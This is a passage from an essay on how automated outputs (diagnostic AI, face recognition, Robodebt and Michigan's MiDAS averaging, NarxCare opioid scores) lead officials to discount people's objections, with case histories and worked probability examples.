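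A high rate of deference may also be sensible. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an image classifier 499 times and deferred to it in 79.2 per cent of those cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9 per cent of the cases where they deferred, but in only 31.7 per cent of those where they did not. Professors of otology held out more often than residents did, but they were still wrong in most of the cases where they held out. An official who usually follows a very accurate system is therefore not necessarily biased, but an objector needs that official to be able to recognise the cases where the system is wrong.

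Ordinary clinics provide some contrary evidence. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments by training a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But the test would not detect occasional deference to a wrong assessment, especially if the doctors would have agreed with most of the assessments anyway.

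### The missing objector

No patient or claimant in these experiments told the participant that the software was wrong. The evidence against the software was a doctor's own first opinion, a scan or a set of records.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others it ran unseen, which let the researchers count how often doctors made the same mistake without prompting. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it in 55.8 per cent of consultations, against 38.8 per cent for those who couldn't. With so few doctors, the gap could be chance (the odds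 ratio was 2.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.89 to 5.19). Even if the gap is real, more than two thirds of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so studies without this kind of comparison could overstate how much doctors defer to an assistant.

The simulated patients had instructions to answer only what the doctor asked, so they could not volunteer an objection. A real patient might interrupt to say that the pain began before she took the tablets, or that she has never had the condition listed in her notes.

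The closest evidence on whether people believe a speaker comes from research on lie detection. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether people's statements about past events were true. They also saw verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector, which varied in accuracy and confidence. The researchers expected people to follow an accurate detector more closely as its confidence rose, but the results only partly supported this. As the title reports, participants wrongly rejected the AI's confident accusations. This error favoured the speaker, the opposite of what happened to Ruth.

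Staff in a benefits office may not be as generous as these participants, who had no budget to protect or manager to satisfy. The statements had also been collected earlier, so the speakers were not responding to the detector. None of these experiments measured how much credibility staff give someone who disputes an output. They can show that people deferred to the output, but not whether they found the objector less credible or never considered the objector's credibility. Of these experiments, only the Dutch work on stereotypes bears on the prejudice that Fricker's definition requires.

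### Why staff follow the output

The obvious reason staff believe an output over a person is that they trust the software. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which studied ordinary chatbot users rather than officials, found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

If misplaced trust is part of the problem, showing people which advice to doubt should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors and six cases. In three of the cases, ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). But the rating was an average from three other language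 models, so a mistake that all three shared could still be rated green.

Some staff defer because checking is hard. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that deference increases when an output is harder to verify, and that junior staff agree with wrong outputs more often. It adds that showing reasons for an output doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks had a similar effect. Ruth's official may have no special faith in the tax record but lack the time to check it, and so could reject Ruth's objection without deciding whether it is true.

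Blame works differently again, because it can make a person follow an output that she doesn't believe. Suppose an official wants only to avoid trouble. If P is the probability of fraud, following the flag is safer for her whenever

P × (blame for clearing a cheat) > (1 − P) × (blame for pursuing an honest claimant)

With the 27 per cent from the earlier example, she will follow the flag if clearing a cheat would bring her more than 2.7 times as much blame as pursuing an honest claimant. If the claimant then produces a good payslip and P falls to 5 per cent, the ratio has to exceed 19. But if her managers investigate every cheat who slips through and never hear about honest people who pay up, the ratio has no upper limit, and no document short of certain proof would change her decision.

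Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that making people answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. This should help objectors only if officials have to answer for wrongly following an output as well as for wrongly overriding it. Allegheny's rule made only overriding harder, since workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case. They still dropped about a third of those cases, so a moderate obstacle does not always make staff follow the output, whereas a ban on overriding leaves them no choice.

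Checking can mislead people if the second piece of evidence comes from the first, as when a reviewer of Ruth's debt looks only at the same tax record. The clearest examples are from police use of face recognition.

### Face matches and arrests

Face recognition software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns the people who look most similar. Police policies commonly describe the result as a lead that officers must corroborate. Washington Post reporters identified 75 American departments that used the software and got records from 40 of them (*Arrested by AI*, 2025). Records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people the software identified despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases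 against the departments' own rules.

That is a count of departments, not arrests, and departments with usable records may not be typical. It shows that the practice is widespread but not how often it leads to the wrong person. The reporters knew of eight wrongful arrests, seven of Black people, and thought these were probably a small sample. Cases in which an officer listened to a suspect and let him go would also be unlikely to reach a newspaper.

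Christopher Gatlin became a suspect in an assault on a security guard near St Louis after detectives ran a blurred image of a hooded, partly masked man through facial recognition software. Eight months after the assault, they showed the guard six photographs. A brain injury from the attack had left him with almost no memory of it. He first leaned towards another man. A detective then urged him to imagine the remaining two in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. That choice was the only evidence when police filed their complaint.

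Even a properly run line-up would have been weaker evidence than it looked, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the man in the video. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a suspect has a 20 per cent chance of being guilty and that the witness would pick a guilty man 60 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 10 per cent of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt to 60 per cent. If the resemblance means the witness would pick an innocent suspect half the time, the probability rises only to 23 per cent. The psychologist Gary Wells made the same point to the Washington Post without the numbers. The same problem arises when an officer compares the two faces and agrees with the software, which had already selected the photograph for its resemblance.

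Gatlin thought he had been at home with his family, but he had no proof of where he was on an ordinary morning eight months earlier, and few innocent people would. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge watched a recording of the line-up, found that the detectives had broken accepted practice and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin later sued for damages, and his claims in that lawsuit are allegations, not findings.

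In other cases the police already had the contrary evidence. Documents from Nijeer Parks's lawsuit in New Jersey show that DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. The town paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on what the officers should have done. In Maryland, Alonzo Sawyer said he had been at his sister-in-law's house during an assault on a bus driver. By his account, he got out of jail only because his wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer who had confirmed the match, and the officer then withdrew the identification. The state's attorney has since said Sawyer should never have been arrested.

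Jason Vernau's case is unusual because the software correctly identified him in the bank's video. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip in a fraud inquiry, and it showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The match could not establish whether he had committed the crime, and his lawyer says that officers never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that officers kept him in custody for almost ten hours, although he offered them evidence that he had attended meetings for work in Southampton on the date of the burglary. He says that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard, and that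 the officers who came to interview him said they already knew from comparing the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. If he is right, someone made the comparison that ruled him out while he was in custody, although the police had both pictures before they went to his home.

Thames Valley Police deny that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling, and say it rested on officers' own visual assessment after the match. Yet they also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Research for the Home Office had found that, at certain settings, the software's false positive rate was 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white ones. At those settings, a match is much weaker evidence against an Asian suspect, and an officer who doesn't know this will give it too much weight. Choudhury has complained and is seeking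 damages, but what officers said to him is known only from his account.

Angela Lipps had better evidence and waited much longer for anyone to look at it. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were searching for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from a bank, and facial recognition software suggested Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge appears to have checked the match only against her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota and knew nobody there. She spent at least four months in jail before her release on Christmas Eve.

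Her lawyer eventually asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud in Fargo. Fargo's police chief has pointed out that prosecutors reviewed the case and found probable cause, but a second official who reads the same file adds no independent evidence about where she was. Her lawyers were considering a lawsuit, and no court had decided whether the police acted unlawfully. Prosecutors dismissed the charges but can bring them again, and the chief said the investigation would continue.

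## How claimants come to carry the burden of proof

Fargo's police could have looked for Angela Lipps's bank records, but her lawyer had to ask for them. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence on a disputed question, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is missing. A government that claims a debt normally carries this burden. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government shifted it to hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. Officials did not have to disbelieve anyone, because recipients who couldn't prove the claimed amount wrong lost by default.

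### A year's pay divided by 26

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how the record matching worked. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, obtained each recipient's earnings, as reported by employers, from the tax office. If these differed from what the recipient had declared, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient didn't reply, replied without explaining the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given. That period was often the whole financial year.

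Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. He truthfully declares no earnings for those 13 fortnights. His employer reports the A$26,000 correctly but gives the whole year as the period of employment, as the tax rules allow. The software divides by 26 and assigns him A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

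To simplify the Australian rules, say that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would then get only A$50, so the man appears to owe

13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

He owes nothing. He and his employer have both told the truth, and nobody has claimed that he earned A$1,000 in any particular fortnight. The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, A$585 in this case, on the assumption that a recipient with a debt must have failed to report a change in income.

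Averaging can also hide a real debt. A woman who earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next, and declares none of it, averages A$100 a fortnight. She is allowed to earn that much without losing any benefit, so the software finds no overpayment. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, because Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually received each fortnight.

The department knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with manual calculations, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to a government summary of the inquiry's findings in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission*. That figure does not show how many debts were too high, or by how much, but it should have ruled out treating an average as proof.

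### Why officials stopped asking employers

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years. It selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but often only after the person had agreed that the result reflected their real pay.

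The new scheme targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about fourteen times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. The department could only do this by removing most of the officers' work. It began to treat the tax data as the primary source and raised debts from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It still had the legal power to demand payslips and bank statements, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but it now told recipients to find them.

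Some of the payslips recipients had to produce were five years old, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. Failure to produce a payslip was therefore very weak evidence of a debt.

Failure to reply was also weak evidence of a debt, because it suggests one only if people who owe nothing are more likely to reply than people who owe something. In the 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond. The department was writing to former recipients at addresses that might be years out of date, or through online accounts they had no reason to check. Others did not understand what it wanted. A system that averaged the income of everyone who failed to reply would therefore raise many debts against people who had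 never seen the request.

The department went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the first online phase.

People who replied could also end up with a false debt. The first letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings, and many did so because the annual figure was right. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread the total over the whole period. The man who earned A$26,000 could therefore have received his false debt whether he ignored the letter or truthfully confirmed his earnings.

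Staff made it hard to ask a person for help. After taking advice on "behavioural insights", the team that designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name was written in two different ways. Ruth's debt in the invented example has much the same cause.

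About 80 per cent of the letters the department sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. The department cited this figure to defend its accuracy, while critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 80 per cent includes every debt the department raised by averaging after someone failed to reply.

### What happened to people who objected

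Recipients who wanted to object first had to work out how their debt had been calculated, because the notices did not explain it. The officials who reviewed disputed debts often knew no more than the recipients did. Luke Baker, a review officer until 2017, told the inquiry that he could find "no rationale" for how the debts arose. According to *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, he also said that staff had no training in reviewing averaged decisions.

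*Robodebt victims told borrow to pay* (The New Daily, 2022) reports that one woman who had worked while studying spent two years contesting a debt of A$14,300. She tracked down multiple payslips, and Centrelink then reduced the debt to A$9,300 without saying why. An official once changed the amount over the telephone, then rang back to say the change was a mistake. Without an explanation, she could not tell whether she really owed the remaining A$9,300 or just lacked the payslips to disprove it.

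A Centrelink whistle-blower alleged in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the minister's office dismissed the claims as incorrect. The Royal Commission found that the department's later decision to add a manual check confirmed at least some of the staff's concerns.

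People who complained in public took a further risk. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, asked for the Centrelink files of recipients who had appeared in news stories. His former media adviser told the inquiry that the minister's side had passed selected details to journalists to "correct the record", according to The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023). The inquiry called Tudge's use of recipients' information an abuse of power. Anyone who read those stories had a good reason to keep quiet, even though the scheme gave debts to people who kept quiet.

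The case of Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, shows how much the weight of an objection could depend on where it was made. She said she had declared her income properly, as many others had told Centrelink. In February 2019 she took her case to the Federal Court, and within a week the department had recalculated her debt. Its former general counsel told the inquiry that an affidavit had made her statement credible. Holmes pointed out that the affidavit came from Masterton's solicitor and was therefore hearsay, weaker evidence than a recipient's own telephone call. She added that such a statement, sworn or not, "wouldn't have stood an ice cube's chance in hell" against the online system, as InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023) reports.

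This was a remark at a hearing, not a formal finding, but it fits what the department did next. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department decided to recalculate from other evidence and reach a debt of zero. This meant accepting her account, but the department hoped it would end the case before a judge could make a ruling on averaging that might end the whole scheme.

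Robodebt does not fit Fricker's theory of testimonial injustice well, because most of these debts arose without anyone hearing what the recipient had to say. Gray's term *obviation* fits better, since the department had designed the process so that it would not depend on what recipients said. But the designers may still have been prejudiced. The inquiry concluded that the scheme exemplified a view of benefit recipients as a drag on the economy, and it criticised ministers for creating the impression that welfare fraud was common when the evidence showed it was minuscule. If officials would never have demanded five-year-old payslips from company directors on the same evidence, contempt for recipients could have shaped the rule even though no prejudiced official ever heard their objections.

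### Winning an appeal without changing the rule

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviews government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records and to use its own legal powers to get them, which in effect returned the burden of proof to the department.

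The department obeyed such orders in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department let the rulings stand. An appeal to the second level would have made the issue public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. Carney told the inquiry that in his long experience the department "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). The official in charge of appeals admitted she had never read the March 2017 ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

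Each recipient therefore had to win the same argument without knowing that others had already won it. People who could not follow the department's paperwork, or had no energy left to appeal, did not benefit from those rulings. The department also failed to tell tribunal members that the earlier rulings existed or that it had not challenged them.

In August 2018 an outside law firm advised the government in a draft opinion that averaging in this way was not permissible. Officials never had the opinion finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019. Two months later the government settled a second Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averages alone.

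The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A first class action settlement added A$112 million. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, lawyers for the recipients returned to court, and on 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) describes this as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. No payment could compensate for all the harm. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

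### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar calculation to reach a harsher conclusion, that claimants were guilty of fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared claims with employers' wage reports and could make that finding itself. According to Bridge Michigan, its designers intended it to run without human oversight. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud.

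Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on what a worker earned each week. A worker who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight for which she claimed benefits. The software treated this as evidence that she had worked and concealed it. In Michigan the mistake led to a finding of dishonesty and a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum, while a similar mistake in Australia led to a debt and a 10 per cent penalty.

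Claimants who later sued the agency said that their only chance to object before a fraud finding was a questionnaire. The agency often sent it to an online account that they had stopped using when their benefits ended. It gave them ten days to say whether they had intentionally provided false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If they didn't reply, the software found fraud. Those who did reply had to defend their honesty without knowing which weeks were in dispute. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor general also found that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it was accusing them.

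The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. People have since applied it to the whole system, including Dale (2023), then the agency's director, in a letter defending the agency's plan to replace the software. In a later stage of the review, the agency had re-examined another 14,454 fraud findings by May 2017 and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

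Even a reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 72 per cent of those 6,872 cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of the person's wages, and the agency complained that employers were often slow to cooperate. Some of the people it cleared may have been working while they claimed. But nearly 5,000 fraud findings were reversed once the agency had to produce the weekly figures itself, so it had punished people without evidence to support the charge. A laid-off worker with ten days to reply had little hope of getting records that a state agency struggled to get from employers.

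The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. When it completed its review of fraud cases two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

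### Proving that you came home

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records appeared to show that they had left the country and not returned. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through Dublin and drive across the border, where nobody routinely checks passports, so the records showed their departure but not their return.

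The authority stopped the payments and then asked parents to prove that they still lived in the United Kingdom. A missing return record is good evidence of emigration only if the government would have recorded the person's return, and it would not have recorded a return through Dublin. The authority's own payroll records could have shown that many of these parents were still working in Britain. After complaints, it apologised, began checking those records first and gave parents a month to reply before stopping payments.

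That month matters because a wrong suspension does harm even if the authority soon corrects it. An Australian who disputed a debt might keep her money for a while, but these parents had to collect documents while receiving less money.

### The case for making claimants prove it

Governments have sensible reasons to ask claimants for evidence. Claimants must report their income, and they know things about their own lives that no database records. An Australian welfare recipient could probably say which months she had worked in a café in 2011, but the café or its accountant was far more likely to know what she earned in a particular fortnight. An office would have got the best evidence by asking her for the dates and her employer for the amounts. Robodebt instead demanded the amounts from her and took the dates from her employer, who did not have to report them more precisely than the financial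 year.

Officials also argued that they used averaging only as a "last resort", when a recipient had given them no better evidence. They had to decide somehow, and the department's chief counsel said that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. The inquiry replied that the evidence must also be capable of supporting the decision. Total earnings of A$26,000 fit 26 fortnights at A$1,000 and 13 at A$2,000 equally well. A recipient's failure to reply doesn't show which is true, so even the best available evidence left the question open. A legislature could require anyone who ignores a letter to repay, but Australia's had not. Such a law would penalise people for not replying, which is hard to defend if the letter went to an old address.

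The argument from cost is stronger, because no department could have investigated 866,857 discrepancies by the old method without hiring many more people. But recipients then had to do the work, and shifting it to them made the scheme look more profitable than it was. Suppose a department finds 100 discrepancies, each for a different person. Of these people, 40 owe A$1,000 each and 60 owe nothing, although the software shows the same debt for all of them. An official can find the truth in any case for A$100. Or the department can write to everyone for next to nothing and bill those who don't reply. Assume that 60 per cent of each group don't reply, and that the department decides correctly in the case of everyone who does.

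| | Officials check every case | Recipients must disprove the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Real debts recovered | A$40,000 | A$40,000 |
| Taken from people who owe nothing | A$0 | A$36,000 |
| Cost of checking | A$10,000 | A$0 |
| Gain on the department's books | A$30,000 | A$76,000 |

The second method looks A$46,000 better, but only A$10,000 of that is saved staff time. The rest is money the department has taken by mistake. A minister who sees only the bottom row will think the scheme is working very well, and it will look even better if fewer people reply.

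Robodebt cost the government more than it saved. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion and achieved about A$406 million. Running the scheme and then winding it back cost about A$971 million, so the inquiry put the net cost at A$565 million, before the latest settlement. These figures include the expense of undoing an unlawful scheme, so they don't prove that every reversal of the burden of proof would lose money. But the scheme also failed for reasons unrelated to the law. The department had overestimated both the number and the average size of the debts, and when the online system failed, it had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer the calls that system was meant to prevent.

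Fraud control can justify acting quickly in some cases. Michigan's unemployment agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. The agency later acknowledged that for six weeks in spring 2020, a sequencing error allowed it to make first payments before its fraud software had screened the claims. A criminal using a stolen identity is unlikely to repay the money, so an agency has good reason to pause a suspicious new claim while it checks the claimant's identity.

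That argument does not apply to a payment made to a known person five years earlier. The money has already gone, and spending a few more weeks asking the employer would make little difference to the chance of recovering it. Fraud was also rare among the people Robodebt pursued, and most of those who really had been overpaid had probably made mistakes in reporting irregular wages.

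## How a risk score lowers the credibility of claimants and patients

Many Robodebt recipients got a false debt without ever explaining themselves to an official, whereas patients usually talk to a doctor. The doctor asks what hurts, what they take and whether they have ever had trouble with drugs, and may see a risk score before they answer. If the score makes her doubt a patient's honesty, she may discount everything else the patient says, including an explanation of why the score is wrong.

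### A patient with high scores

WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan, identified only by her middle name, Kathryn, who went to hospital in severe pain in July 2020. She had endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and took opioids for it when needed. Surgeons had once removed a life-threatening growth from her ovary, and she feared another. Doctors did an ultrasound, admitted her for observation and gave her opioids through a drip.

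By Kathryn's account, a staff member told her on the fourth day that the opioids would stop. The staff member said Kathryn didn't realise "how high some scores are in your chart", and that given her prescriptions it was "quite obvious that you need help that is not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist's office wrote that it was dropping her as a patient because of "a report from the NarxCare database".

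Kathryn eventually found a possible explanation. She owned two sick rescue dogs, and vets had prescribed them opioids, sedatives and barbiturates. Pharmacies record an animal's prescriptions under the owner's name, so she may have appeared to be getting several kinds of drug from several doctors. The company behind NarxCare says that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score, and nobody has confirmed that they did so here. Kathryn also took a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for post-traumatic stress, and combining these drugs with opioids makes an overdose more likely. A doctor might have changed her treatment for that reason while still believing her. But the member of staff took her report of pain as a sign of a drug problem.

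### What goes into the scores

NarxCare is software for doctors and pharmacists from Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss. It uses prescription drug monitoring programmes, the databases in which American states record who receives opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the country's 54 programmes use NarxCare, while Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reports only that more than half of the states do. Most states require doctors to check the database when they prescribe these drugs, and doctors who don't can lose their licences.

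Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains how the software calculates three *Narx Scores* for each patient, covering narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. They compare the patient's prescriptions over the past two years with those of everyone else in the database. The software converts each factor to a rough percentile between 0 and 99 and takes a weighted average. In the company's example, a patient scores 77 for the number of prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for the quantity of opioids, 0 for sedatives and 57 for overlapping prescriptions. The opioid quantity counts three times and the overlaps twice, so the average is

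(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63

The software then adds the number of active prescriptions as a final digit. This patient has two, so the doctor sees a narcotic score of 632.

NarxCare also calculates an Overdose Risk Score from 000 to 999, which indicates how likely the patient is to die of an accidental overdose. The company built the score by applying logistic regression, a simple form of machine learning, to the records of more than 5,000 people who had died and about 500,000 who had not. All nine inputs come from the prescription database. The total opioid dose over the past year counts for roughly 25 to 30 per cent, the number of pharmacies comes next, and the last three inputs count for less than 1 per cent.

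None of these scores measures honesty. Someone who takes a high dose exactly as prescribed may be at risk of an overdose. A Narx Score can also seem to contradict a true statement. Bamboo Health gives the example of a woman who takes benzodiazepines and has no opioids on her record. Her narcotic score is still above zero, because the company wants to alert doctors to the danger of combining the two drugs. If she says she has never taken opioids, a doctor who doesn't know about this adjustment could think she is lying.

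When Kathryn was in hospital, the inputs to the overdose score were still secret. The company said in its promotional material that the model might include medical claims, health records and criminal justice data, but it told WIRED that every score used only the monitoring databases. The list of inputs it published in 2023 matches what it told WIRED. However, it has not published the exact formula, and a newer version of the score uses different variables.

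Many health systems display Narx Scores at the top of a patient's record or beside vital signs such as blood pressure. Bamboo Health encourages doctors to look at the scores early in an appointment. It also warns repeatedly that a score should never be the sole reason for refusing a drug. A doctor can follow that warning and still use the score to decide whether to believe the patient, which then affects all her other reasons for refusing the drug.

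### The score as a sign of who can be trusted

Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, uses Kathryn's case to explain this effect. When an X-ray shows a broken bone, a doctor hardly needs to ask whether the patient is honest about the pain. Chronic pain often leaves nothing to see, so the doctor has to decide whether to trust the patient, and looks for what Pozzi, following Fricker, calls *markers of trustworthiness*. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one such marker. Pozzi argues that doctors now treat the opioid score as a marker too, and that a high score therefore makes a patient less believable.

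Pozzi's evidence comes from studies of clinicians. In one, by Leichtling and colleagues, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with a worrying record in the monitoring database unless the condition was acute and they could verify it. Pozzi also cites Hildebran and colleagues as showing that conversations about such records tend to cut patients off and create distrust. These studies suggest that clinicians give the database a lot of weight. But they concern prescription records in general, so they don't show how much a risk score influences clinicians beyond the list of prescriptions itself. Refusing to prescribe also doesn't prove disbelief, since a doctor may trust a new patient and still think a drug too dangerous.

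Pozzi then argues that the score cannot justify the loss of trust, because it is illegitimate to apply patterns in a population to an individual without considering that person's situation. She also objects that the score uses criminal history, which would disadvantage racial minorities because police arrest them more often. Bamboo Health later published nine inputs, and criminal history is not among them, so that objection fails for the version they describe. Her point about populations is also too strong. Group statistics are legitimate evidence about a person, as they were for the fraud flags, but a doctor should rely on them less once the patient supplies better evidence. Pozzi could argue more simply that Bamboo Health tested its overdose score against deaths, so the results give doctors no reason to think that people with high scores lie more often.

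Some invented numbers show how far the damage can spread. Suppose that an honest patient's statements are correct 95 per cent of the time and a dishonest patient's 30 per cent of the time. If t is the probability that a patient is honest, a doctor who knows nothing else should give any one statement a credibility of

0.95 × t + 0.30 × (1 − t)

At t = 0.9 this is about 89 per cent. If a high score leads the doctor to lower t to 0.4, it falls to 56 per cent. The same drop applies to what the patient says about her pain, her past and her dogs, so the score she disputes makes her objection less credible.

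The doctor can avoid this circular reasoning by checking the objection without relying on the patient's word. NarxCare lists each prescription and lets a doctor look up the prescriber's full name and address, which might have revealed a veterinary clinic in Kathryn's case. Some states mark animals' prescriptions with a paw print, although the marked prescriptions can apparently still raise the owner's score.

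Ryan Ward, who campaigns for people recovering from addiction in Florida, got past his risk score by offering other evidence of his credibility. He takes buprenorphine, an opioid that treats addiction and prevents overdoses, and six pharmacies had turned him away. At a seventh, he began by showing the pharmacist his LinkedIn page, which described his job and advocacy. She looked him up and found an extremely high overdose score, but saw that it made no sense to refuse him a drug that prevents overdoses because he might overdose. Three years later, other pharmacies were still refusing him. Bamboo Health now acknowledges that buprenorphine can raise the overdose score significantly and tells doctors to check for it.

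Pozzi calls the injustice structural because other doctors can, in principle, notice and correct one doctor's prejudice, whereas a score follows the patient from one doctor to the next. Kathryn told WIRED that she could always tell when a doctor or pharmacist had seen her score, because their whole manner changed. UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* describes another patient, whose doctor said he could not prescribe pain medicine because NarxCare had identified her as high risk. The company behind NarxCare left complaints to the states, and some states did not let patients correct errors. Pozzi's companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores*, treats the secrecy of the algorithm as a further wrong.

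### Would doctors disbelieve these patients anyway?

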